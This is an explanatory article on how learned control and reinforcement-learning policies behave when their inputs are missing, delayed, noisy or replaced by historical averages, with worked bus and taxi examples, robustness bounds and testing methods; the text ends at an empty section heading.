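# Learned decision policies with missing or noisy inputs, and historical averages as substitutes

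## What a policy's inputs are and how they fail

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training, whereas older control software follows rules that an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs an action. Suppose a taxi company trains one to send idle cars around a city. The simulator used for training always supplies the current number of waiting customers in each district, and the policy learns to move cars towards districts where that number is rising. Once the policy is in use in the real city, the demand figures reach the dispatcher a day late. On Tuesday evening the network still needs a number for each district. The dispatcher can enter Monday's figure, the mean of many past Tuesday evenings, a forecast or a zero, and the network will send cars out based on whichever number it gets.

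The company is invented, but its problem is common. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) contrasts perfect simulators, which offer full visibility and no delay, with real systems, almost all of which are only partly observable. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes a learned policy for holding buses in Chicago that used passenger loads estimated partly from historical averages, because live counts are rarely available.

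A live input is a reading taken at the moment of decision. A substitute is any value used in place of a live input that is missing or suspect. Statisticians call making this substitution "imputation." A historical average is a substitute equal to the mean of past readings, often from the same hour, type of day or place.

### States, observations and beliefs

The usual mathematical model behind such policies is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, meaning its true condition: for the taxi fleet, where every car is and how many people are waiting in each district. The policy picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and a number called the reward scores the step, for instance minus one for every minute a customer waits. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted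 return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything useful for predicting the next state, so older history adds nothing. But a deployed policy receives only an observation, which is whatever the sensors and data feeds deliver, and the assumption can hold for the world while failing for the observations. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, point out that when part of the state is missing, the rest may no longer be enough to predict the next state, and earlier observations can become useful. For example, the taxi dispatcher has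 no figure for tonight's demand at the harbour, but the past hour's pick-ups give some indication of it.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) builds this gap into the model. It adds an observation function $O(z \mid s)$, the probability of receiving observation $z$ when the true state is $s$. The policy can then work from a belief, a probability distribution over the possible true states given everything observed and done so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

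$$b'(s') \propto O(z \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ moves the system from state $s$ to $s'$. The sum projects the old belief one step forward, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. A belief is a complete summary of the history, so a policy that has it doesn't need the raw record. But this approach takes a lot of computation. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) note in *Missingness-MDPs* that finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. Many learned policies keep no belief and treat a single list of numbers as if it were correct.

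### Six ways an input goes wrong

- Some inputs never exist. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, study road networks in which some intersections have no sensors, so the signals there have never had a direct reading of the traffic around them.
- Others come and go. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets). It reads 71 magnetic probes and 43 flux loops, any of which can fail between experimental runs or in the middle of one. Such losses can be large: according to Caltrans' *Improving Transportation Information Resilience*, a project summary from California's transport department, about a third of the state's vehicle count stations were not reporting data.
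- A delayed input is correct but old, like the taxi company's demand figures. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the standard treatment. If the policy receives the state from $\Delta$ steps ago, one adds the $\Delta$ actions taken since, and the enlarged record supports a belief about the present. With that record as its state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again.
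- A noisy input scatters around the truth. Pronello and Garzón Ruiz (2023), in *Evaluating the Performance of Video-Based Automated Passenger Counting Systems in Real-World Conditions*, tested a commercial camera system for buses whose maker claimed 98% accuracy, and measured 53% for boardings and 55% for alightings. (Their measure does not separate scatter from a consistent lean.) The number of people aboard is boardings minus alightings, so the mistakes pile up as the bus goes along, and some operators reset the figure to zero after each journey.
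- A biased input errs in one direction. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) mentions cameras that lose their calibration and temperature sensors that suffer damage after a policy is already in use. Taking more readings averages noise away and leaves bias untouched.
- A frozen input repeats an old value. Pronello and colleagues (2025), in *Wi-Fi Sensing and Passenger Counting*, compared a Wi-Fi passenger counter with manual counts on a bus in Asti, Italy. Over four trips the counter reported one passenger almost without a break, while the people counting by hand recorded a load that changed from stop to stop.

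Software can detect a lost reading if it leaves a gap, but late, noisy, biased and frozen readings arrive as ordinary numbers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that in real systems a sensor that drops out often leaves a default value in its place, so a lost reading may also look like an ordinary number.

### Why a reading is missing

Why readings go missing matters as much as how many do. Statisticians call the reason the missingness mechanism and, following a 1976 classification by Donald Rubin, distinguish three kinds. Wendland and colleagues illustrate them with a doctor who relies on a patient's recorded temperature and heart rate. If a loosely attached thermometer sometimes drops out regardless of the patient's condition, the temperature is missing completely at random. If the heart rate goes unrecorded more often at some recorded temperatures than at others, it is missing at random.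 That name misleads many people because the gaps do follow a pattern, though the recorded values fully account for it. If the temperature goes unrecorded because of its own value, it is missing not at random.

A passenger counter that fails in a crowd belongs to this last kind. Suppose 30% of trips are crowded, with 50 passengers, and the rest are quiet, with 10, so the true mean is 22. Suppose also that the counter returns nothing on 60% of crowded trips and 5% of quiet ones. The recorded trips are then mostly quiet, and their mean load is about 16. The trips with no reading are mostly crowded and average about 43 passengers, but an operator who fills each gap with the historical average enters 16. Collecting more years of data from the same counter will not correct this error.

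The Wi-Fi counter in Asti, which estimates the load from signals that passengers' phones emit, had a milder form of this fault. It showed no significant error with four or five people aboard, but with more than 25 it undercounted by 14.83 people on average. Pronello and colleagues suspect that bodies packed together block the signals. Pronello heads the company that makes the counter, which if anything makes the unflattering result easier to believe. The data on individual phones are missing not at random, so a policy that receives only the total receives a biased count.

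The mechanism also determines whether a gap is evidence. In the belief update, "no reading" enters through the factor $O(z \mid s')$. Wendland and colleagues prove that if values are missing completely at random or at random, this factor is the same for every state compatible with the observed values, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The policy can then update its belief without the sensors' failure rates. Computing the best policy still requires those rates, because they determine which beliefs the policy is likely to act on. The factor does not cancel for the counter that fails more often on crowded buses, so a missing report raises the chance of a crowded bus from 30% to about 84%.

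The missingness mechanism depends on more than the sensor. Chasalow and colleagues built a small grid world in which the colour of a square signals danger, and made readings go missing more often on the dangerous colours. The other readings were missing at random if the colour was always observed, but the same rule made them missing not at random when the colour could go missing too. In another version, fog hid readings in only one corner, so a missing reading revealed the agent's location. There, an agent that treated "missing" as a separate value matched or beat one of the two multiple-imputation methods, which sometimes placed the agent outside the fog.

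Recorded data alone may not show which mechanism made values go missing. Wendland and colleagues offer guarantees for learning some mechanisms from past records, but they exclude cases where a value affects whether it is recorded. Identifying the mechanism then requires a second source of data to check against, which in Asti was a hand count at 4,926 stops over 19 days.

### Why the network acts anyway

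A neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, so any list of numbers of the right length produces an output. No output indicates that the inputs are nonsensical unless the designers added one for that purpose. A missing value has to be replaced with a number before the calculation can start. Engineers commonly standardise inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so filling a blank with zero substitutes the mean, sometimes without anyone quite choosing to. Sorokin and colleagues note that switching off a sensor in their tokamak controller amounts to substituting its running mean. Their network received no flag to show which sensors were off.

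A policy may respond to a strange input with high confidence instead of spreading the probability evenly over several actions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied classifiers made of the most common kind of unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Far from the training data, such networks almost always give high-confidence answers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains why. The network is a patchwork of linear functions, and far enough out in one direction the input stays within a single patch. There the scores for the possible answers move apart linearly, and a wide lead for one score counts as confidence. Confidence cannot grow without bound where inputs have a limited range, as in images.

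*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that on unfamiliar inputs, a network's predictions often move towards a constant, which is frequently the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. A policy that behaved this way would fall back on a default action, which might or might not be harmless. The paper leaves multi-step decisions to later work. *XQCfD* (2026) treats the behaviour of policies trained to imitate demonstrations as undefined outside the demonstrated situations, and its method needs a specially designed network to get evenly spread actions there.

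These results all concern inputs unlike the training data, but a historical average may resemble that data. It sits near the middle of the range the network trained on, so it looks normal on its own, and the network responds as it would to a real reading of the same value.

### A wrong reading or a new world

A dispatcher who notices an odd number also has to work out whether the reading is wrong or the situation is new. If the data show 400 customers waiting at the harbour on a Tuesday, either the feed is broken and demand hasn't changed, or a concert has just ended and the count is correct.

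Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly changes what the policy observes but not how the environment works, though it can make a fully observable problem partially observable. A semantic anomaly changes how the environment works. Their test environments create both with the same kind of random disturbance, which imitates a faulty sensor when added to the observation and alters what happens next when added to the state. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, list the standard test cases for each type. Sensor noise, shutdown, calibration failure and drift are sensory, while wind, altered gravity and changes to a robot's body are semantic. The concert fits neither definition exactly, since the city works as usual and only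 the demand is unusual, but for choosing a remedy it belongs with the semantic anomalies.

Replacing 400 with the Tuesday average is reasonable if the feed is broken, but if the concert is real, it discards the one correct piece of information the policy had, and the cars go elsewhere. A detector that scores how unusual an input is may raise the same alarm in both cases, so someone has to decide beforehand how to tell them apart.

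The natural order for deploying such a policy is to estimate how much harm each input fault could do, then measure that harm before the policy goes into service. Choosing substitutes comes next, because an input whose loss does almost no harm does not need an elaborate one. If a fault still does too much harm even with a good substitute, the policy needs training with inputs missing. The last steps are to monitor the live inputs and set up a fallback controller, a simpler rule that takes over when operators can no longer trust the policy's inputs.

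## How an input error becomes a loss of performance

Suppose the taxi company's feed shows 40 people waiting at the harbour when only 10 are there. The network sends too many cars, and the extra drivers find no passengers. The error also affects later decisions, because it leaves the rest of the city with fewer cars than usual for that hour. The network rarely encountered this arrangement in training, so its next action may be poor even if the feed has recovered by then.

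A policy operates in a closed loop, meaning that its actions affect what it observes next, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. A wrong input leads to a wrong action, which leads to a different state, which then produces inputs that the policy has rarely encountered.

Researchers have studied the last of these steps most closely in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The training data cover only situations that the expert reached, so a small mistake can take the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes further mistakes. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how far these compounding errors explain why many robots do better when they carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, compounding errors played a part,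 but a missing input had a much stronger influence. The demonstrators' choices depended on earlier steps, while the policies received only the latest two camera frames.

In theory, errors can compound severely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances fade by themselves, if the learned policy is smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, but imitating the expert well on one destabilises the other. When choices are discrete, the growth is at most polynomial, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations keep it limited. These results concern the hardest cases,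 so they don't predict what a particular fleet or robot will do. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains the growth by the system's stability, or how strongly it reacts to a small push.

### Small errors near a decision boundary

A policy that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a motor's torque, often responds to a slightly wrong input with a slightly wrong action. A policy that chooses from a list usually scores each option and takes the highest, so its action stays the same until the error is big enough to change which option scores highest.

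Suppose the dispatcher's network scores "send this car to the harbour" at 10.2 and "send it to the station" at 10.0, and each waiting customer at the harbour adds 0.3 to the first score. If the feed misses one customer, the car goes to the station. If the harbour had scored 14, the feed could have missed 13 customers without changing the choice. The margin between the two best scores therefore determines how much input error is possible before the choice changes. CROP, a method Wu and colleagues published in 2022, averages the scores over noisy copies of the input, then uses this margin to calculate a radius within which input errors cannot change the action.

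An input error that flips the policy's choice near the decision boundary may cause little loss. If the scores are accurate, the two options have nearly the same value there, and the wrong choice loses 0.2. The loss becomes serious if the scores are wrong or if the choice keeps flipping, because a car that turns around at every update reaches neither place.

The effect of an input error on performance also depends on the agent's state. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The agent can lose nearly all its information and still recover on open ground, where neighbouring positions lead to similar futures, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. A sensor's average error rate does not reflect this difference between states.

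### A system small enough to calculate

Let $x$ be the number of minutes by which a bus has fallen behind its planned gap to the bus in front. A late bus finds more people waiting, spends longer at the stop and gets later still, so suppose that the deviation grows by 20% from one stop to the next. A policy reads $x$ and tells the driver to hold or hurry by an amount $u$:

$$x' = 1.2x + u, \qquad u = -x$$

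With correct readings, $x' = 0.2x$, and four fifths of any deviation disappears at each stop.

If the reading contains noise $w$, independent from one stop to the next, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the policy corrects by $-(x + w)$, which gives $x' = 0.2x - w$. In the long run, the variance $V$ of the bus's deviation satisfies $V = 0.04V + s^2$, so $V = s^2/0.96$, or about $1.04\,s^2$. The feedback loop therefore amplifies the sensor noise only slightly.

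A constant bias $b$ gives $x' = 0.2x - b$, which settles at $-1.25b$, so the error is lasting but bounded. If the feed always shows buses one minute later than they are, the buses end up running 1.25 minutes early.

Finally, suppose the reading disappears and the operator enters its historical average. The average is 0 because the policy kept the deviations close to 0 while the history was recorded. The policy receives 0 and outputs 0, which switches the control off. The deviation then follows $x' = 1.2x$ and grows from one minute to 6.2 minutes in ten stops.

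At the moment of the switch, the average is typically about as accurate as the noisy sensor was, because its error is $-x$ and $x$ was typically about as large as the noise under that sensor. But the direction of the sensor's error varies from stop to stop, and the loop corrects the result. The average's error always cancels out exactly the deviation that needs correcting, and it grows with that deviation. A policy can therefore tolerate noise and still fail when the reading is absent, so adding noise to an input is a poor test of how the policy handles a missing one.

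The effect also depends on whether the missing readings are scattered or consecutive. If each reading goes missing independently with probability $p$, the mean of $x^2$ is multiplied at each stop by $0.04(1-p) + 1.44p$. This factor is below 1 when $p$ is below about 0.69, so the mean squared deviation still shrinks if the bus line loses half its readings at random. Ten missing readings in a row, however, multiply the deviation by about six.

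All of this depends on deviations growing by a factor of 1.2 at each stop without control. If they instead shrink by a fifth at each stop, switching the control off leaves $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, of the original deviation after ten stops, and substituting the average does no harm. In a stable test system that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be hard for policies that learn by imitation, sending no control signal gave larger errors at first than the learned policies did. But those errors did not accumulate, and sending no signal eventually outperformed every learned policy.

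The counterpart of the factors 0.2 and 1.2 in larger systems is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average rate, on a logarithmic scale, at which two almost identical starting states move apart. A positive value means that small differences grow. For the bus, the exponent is $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ with the control on and $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$ with it off. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated it for policies from three standard training algorithms on seven simulated tasks. Two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, gave negative exponents on the three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. All three algorithms gave positive exponents on the four walking, standing and running tasks. With no control, the exponent was zero on every task, so the trained policies had introduced the sensitivity. In one walking task, changing the initial angle of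 the torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps and to large differences in total reward.

Young and Pugeault disturbed the true state, not the reading. A single wrong reading has much the same effect one step later, because it produces a slightly wrong action and so a slightly different state. But diverging states do not always reduce performance. The third algorithm, Dreamer V3, was mildly chaotic on the pole-balancing task, yet its different trajectories all stayed in a region with high rewards.

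### A bound on the worst loss

For a system too large to solve by hand, one can look for a guarantee that the loss will not exceed some figure. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set up a model for this, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step an adversary replaces the true state $s$, as the policy observes it, with any $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$ of allowed errors, for instance all readings within 1% of the truth. The true state is untouched and moves on according to the action taken. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted return with correct readings and $\tilde V(s)$ its return against the most damaging adversary. The theorem reads:

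$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single reward. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the error shifts the policy's action probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the actions the policy might take with the error do not overlap with those it might take without it. So the loss is at most a constant times the largest shift that an allowed error can cause in any state.

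With a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem's constant is $182\,R_{\max}$, which is slightly too small. Suppose a policy earns $R_{\max}$ at every step while it picks the safe action, but a single wrong action brings $-R_{\max}$ at that step and every later one. The policy always picks the safe action when readings are true, and picks the wrong one with probability 0.001 when a reading is corrupted. The expected loss is then $0.198\,R_{\max}$, but the theorem's bound is only $0.182\,R_{\max}$. The constant $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $200\,R_{\max}$ here, is large enough for this case.

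The corrected form also shows why the bound can be loose. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, accounts for the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other accounts for how long each mistake keeps reducing performance. In the example with the trap, the effects of a mistake are permanent, and the bound is almost exact for small shifts. If a taxi fleet instead recovers one step after every mistake, the loss is at most a tenth of the bound. The theorem uses no information about how the system recovers, so its bound must hold even for the trap.

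The bound also stops being informative when errors can shift the action probabilities by even a small amount. With a discount factor of 0.9, every return lies between $-10\,R_{\max}$ and $10\,R_{\max}$, so no loss can exceed $20\,R_{\max}$. The bound exceeds that maximum as soon as an error can shift the action probabilities by more than 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.01. For a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so one state in which an allowed error can change the choice makes the bound useless. The bound is also useless for the bus policy $u = -x$, because any error changes the action and makes the distance 1, even though noise hardly hurts this policy by the calculation above.

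### What newer certificates add

A certificate is a proven lower limit on how well a given policy performs under input errors of a given size. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, start from the 2020 bound, with its printed constant, and replace the shift in action probabilities with a quantity computed from the network's weights. For each layer, they compute a number that limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and the product $\tilde L$ of these numbers limits the magnification by the whole network. For a policy that assigns graded probabilities to a list of actions, the loss is then at most $\alpha \tilde L \varepsilon / 4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the input error.

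This is much easier to compute than a maximum over all states, but it is looser still. With three layers that each have a factor of 5, $\tilde L$ is 125, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.003. If the inputs are standardised, that is 0.3% of a standard deviation. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and they give a second version that averages over the states the policy visits instead of taking the worst one, though it still uses the worst allowed error in each state.

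Their main theorem is that pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, can never loosen the certificate for a fixed set of weights. The paper's title claims more than this theorem proves. If two parts of a network respond to the same input in opposite ways and cancel out, pruning one of them lowers $\tilde L$ but makes the network sensitive to an input that previously had no effect. In experiments on three simulated robots, moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the original performance under correct inputs.

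*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives a lower bound on the return of a whole episode that holds with high probability. The method deliberately adds random noise to the policy's inputs. A reading with an error then produces a spread of noisy inputs that overlaps with the spread from the correct reading, and the more the two overlap, the less the error can change what the policy does. The method computes the bound from this overlap and sampled episodes, using convex optimisation. The bound can also account for risk, so that a policy with erratic returns scores lower than a steady one with the same mean.

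The error budget in this method covers the entire episode, and the analysis assumes that all of it falls on the first reading. In the lunar-lander test, the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. With a total error of 0.05, the distributions of noisy inputs with and without the error differ by at most 38%. With a total error of 0.2, they can differ by 95%, which leaves little performance that the method can guarantee. If the total is calculated as the square root of the summed squared errors, a steady error of 0.02 in one input reaches 0.2 after 100 steps. Replacing a standardised input with its average for 100 steps typically produces a total error of about 10. The certificates therefore suit small or brief errors, and a long outage produces far more error than they can usefully cover.

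### Random errors, worst-case errors and shared errors

Certificates assume that someone picks the most harmful error available, which can do far more damage than sensor noise. Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy trained to play the video game Pong. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, and the policy's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

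The number of inputs largely explains how much more harm adversarial errors do than random ones. Suppose the margin between two actions depends equally on $n$ inputs, each with an error of size $\varepsilon$. Errors with random signs mostly cancel, so they typically shift the margin in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. An adversary who gives every error the harmful sign shifts it in proportion to $n\varepsilon$. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, the adversary's shift is 84 times the typical random one. For the bus, which has one input, the two are close. If the error is never more than $e$ minutes, an adversary can hold the bus $1.25e$ minutes off its target, while random errors spread evenly over the same range make the bus's deviation from target vary with a standard deviation of $0.59e$ minutes.

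A worst-case figure is therefore far too pessimistic for independent noise in a policy with many inputs. The errors from historical averages, however, are not independent. On a rainy evening, demand may be above average in all 30 of the taxi company's districts, so every average is too low. These errors aren't chosen to do harm, but they don't cancel either, so a simulation that draws a separate random error for each district will underestimate the loss.

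### Lost information and misleading substitutes

Two different things cause the loss when an input disappears. The information is gone, and the policy treats whatever replaces it as a true reading. Let $J_{\text{full}}$ be the expected return of the best policy that has every input, $J_{\text{without}}$ that of the best policy that must do without the missing one, and $J_{\text{sub}}$ that of the policy actually in use, fed with the substitute. Then:

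$$J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{sub}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{without}})}_{\text{loss from missing information}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{without}} - J_{\text{sub}})}_{\text{loss from the substitute}}$$

Neither part can be negative. The first is out of reach of any substitute or retraining, and only a new source of information can reduce it. A better substitute or a better-trained policy can reduce the second. (If the policy falls short of the best even with all its inputs, that shortfall also ends up in the second part, and one should subtract it before blaming the substitute.)

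A delayed reading on the bus line shows how much the two parts of the loss can differ. Suppose that traffic adds a random disturbance of variance $q$ at each stop. With current readings, the best correction is $u = -1.2x$, which leaves a deviation with variance $q$. If each reading arrives one stop late, the best policy estimates the current deviation from the old reading and the last correction, missing only the latest disturbance. The variance rises to $2.44q$, so the missing information adds $1.44q$. A policy that treats the old reading as current and applies $u = -x$ to it repeatedly overcorrects. Even without traffic, the deviation keeps swinging between late and early, with a full cycle about every seven stops. With traffic, the swings keep growing, so almost all of this policy's loss comes from the substitute.

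Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, analysed both parts for systems with a finite number of states. On the second, they asked how much data a policy needs in order to learn to act well with late readings. They measured regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that gets the same late readings. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a constant $D$ equal to one more than the longest delay, the regret grows at most like

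$$\min(H, D)^{5/2} \sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as $K$ increases. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. The dependence on $S$ and $A$ is the same as with full information, which is better than one might expect. With five actions and a delay of four steps, 625 different action sequences can follow each old state, and a naive method would have to learn about each of them separately. Finding the best policy by computation can still be intractable, since planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general.

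When some readings never arrive, learning takes more data, because estimating how the system moves requires two successive readings. If each reading arrives with probability $\lambda$, the regret bound is multiplied by roughly $1/\lambda^2$ for small $\lambda$. This factor is 4 if half of the readings arrive and 100 if one in ten does. A second theorem gives a bound that grows more slowly with the number of states, but only if the share of missing readings stays below $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions (20% with five actions). Both theorems assume that whether a reading goes missing does not depend on the state, and that the policy knows when one is missing. A passenger counter that fails in crowds violates the first assumption, and a frozen sensor that keeps reporting its last value violates the second.

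Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit for the first part of the split, the loss from delay. Its main term is the difference, at each step, between the expected reward when the policy learns the state before choosing the best action and the best expected reward when it must choose first. Suppose one free taxi can serve either the harbour or the station, a crowd is equally likely to be at either, and going to the right place earns 1. The expected reward is 1 if the location is known first and 0.5 if the policy has to guess, so the term is 0.5. If the system is deterministic, the policy can calculate the present state from an old one and its own actions, so the loss from delay is zero.

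Performance can also drop suddenly as the delay grows. In a two-state system that Chen and colleagues constructed, a delay of $d$ steps has no effect on performance, but a delay of $d + 1$ steps loses half of the only available reward. The state stays fixed up to a certain step, the reward depends on acting correctly just afterwards, and with one extra step of delay the observation arrives too late. Even if a ten-minute delay is harmless, an operator cannot assume that an eleven-minute delay will be too.

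They also measured the gap in a simulated system with 20 states arranged in a line, five actions and ten steps per episode. Only the two middle states give a reward, which is 1 per step. Each action has its intended effect 99% of the time in one version of the system and 80% of the time in the other.

| Delay in steps | Gap, 99% version | Gap, 80% version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.178 |
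| 2 | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.328 |

Delays that varied at random gave smaller gaps, up to 0.081 and 0.119. Gaps were larger for longer delays and for more randomness, which appears to match the theory. But in the system as the paper describes it, the true gap should be zero at every delay. One of the five actions always moves towards the middle and the other four always move away, so the best policy repeats that one action whatever the state and needs no readings. The experiment may have differed from its description, or the different starting conditions for each delay may have produced the gaps, but the theorems do not depend on the table.

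On the bus line, with the best possible use of readings that arrive 0, 1, 2 or 3 stops late, the variance of the deviation is 1, 2.44, 4.51 or 7.50 times $q$, and it grows without limit as the delay increases. If deviations instead shrink by a fifth at each stop on their own, the same delays give 1, 1.64, 2.05 and 2.31 times $q$, and the variance stays at 2.78 times $q$ even with no readings.

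## Measuring the loss before deployment

Most systems are harder to solve by hand than the bus line, and general bounds on the loss are often too loose to be useful. An operator therefore usually has to measure the loss by running the policy in a simulator with the input faults it will encounter in service. The measured loss depends on which faults the operator simulates and what they compare the policy with.

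### A list of inputs and their faults

The first step is to list every input and record how often it fails, how long its failures last, how late it arrives, and what number the policy receives when the input is missing. These figures should come from the logs of the live system, because a simulator delivers every reading on time unless someone programs delays or failures into it. The replacement number matters because a feed that drops to zero and a feed that repeats its last value need separate tests.

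The list should also include causes of failure that several inputs share. Suppose two of the taxi company's district feeds are each down 2% of the time. If they fail independently, they are down together for about 3.5 hours a year. If half of each feed's downtime comes from a data link that both use, they are down together for about 88 hours a year.

A policy with 30 inputs has more than a billion combinations of missing inputs, so nobody can test them all. Inputs can go missing together because of a shared cause, so testers can choose a manageable number of combinations, such as one for each data link, server, power supply and outside supplier.

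### Four runs for comparison

Suppose the taxi company loses its demand feed and fills the gap with historical averages. It simulates the same set of evenings five times, with these results:

| Run | Customers served per evening |
|---|---|
| Policy with all inputs | 1,000 |
| Policy trained without the demand feed | 940 |
| Simple rule: send idle cars to the nearest district that has none | 880 |
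| Policy in use, fed the historical average | 850 |
| Doing nothing: idle cars stay where they are | 800 |

The policy trained without the feed serves 60 fewer customers than the policy with all inputs, which is an estimate of the loss from missing information. The policy fed the average serves another 90 fewer, which is the loss from the substitute. Until the company has reduced that second loss, it should switch to the simple rule whenever the feed fails, because the rule serves 30 more customers than the policy fed the average. Together, the two losses come to 150 customers, which is 15% of those served with all inputs and three quarters of the 200 that the policy adds compared with doing nothing.

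The estimated value of the missing information depends on how well the policy without the input was trained. If that policy was trained badly, the estimate is too high and the substitute looks better than it is. It helps to train several versions of that policy, each with as much training as the original.

On the bus line where deviations grow by 20% per stop, a policy trained without readings learns to do nothing, because a blind correction is as likely to push a bus the wrong way as the right way. The original policy also does nothing when given the historical average of zero, so the loss from the substitute is zero. These comparisons would save an operator the effort of refining the average, which would not help unless it included information about the current deviation.

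Doing nothing can also be a strong baseline. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (Tresca, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulated a fleet in Luxembourg during the afternoon peak. The learned policy earned $36,700, within 2.3% of the $37,600 earned by a planner that knew all future demand. But a fleet that never repositioned its idle cars earned $34,700, so the learned policy achieved only about two thirds of the planner's gain over doing nothing. A rule that spread idle cars evenly achieved nearly half of that gain.

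The choice of measure can also change the ranking. A planner with a noisy demand forecast earned $37,400, more than the learned policy, but its customers waited 281 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds under the learned policy and 269 seconds with no repositioning.

### Removing inputs

The next step is to remove each input alone and then remove the groups that fail together, filling each gap exactly as the live system would. Removing inputs only one at a time can understate the loss if two of them carry the same information. If app requests and phone bookings rise and fall together, the taxi policy may do well when one is missing but badly when both are.

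*From Pixels to Cooperation* (Akin, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of removing an input from a pair of simulated agents searching a maze for a beacon. One agent sees the walls but not the beacon, and the other hears the beacon but sees nothing. Both must reach it within 500 steps. The main model succeeded in 91.4% of episodes with all its inputs, and in 85.2% when zeros replaced the sound on a random half of the steps. A second model, which joins the agents' inputs into one long list, fell from 82.1% to 30.9%. A version of the main model trained with no sound never succeeded.

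Akin and colleagues credit the main model's memory, which carries an estimate of the situation across the gaps. But they describe the second model as having the same memory and differing only in how it combines the agents' inputs. The main model weights each agent's input by its relevance to the current estimate, which is a more likely explanation. The study is weak evidence in any case, because the first author's email address contains another person's name and it is unclear from the description how the agent that cannot perceive the beacon would find it without information from its partner.

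The test also covers only short gaps. If each step has an even chance of losing its sound, the longest gap in 500 steps is typically about eight steps. An outage of 250 steps in a row removes as much sound, but the memory would have to bridge a far longer gap. The version trained with no sound doesn't test this case either, because its outage never ends. Dividing the loss into its two parts would require a policy trained with the sound missing on half of the steps.

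### Raising the noise

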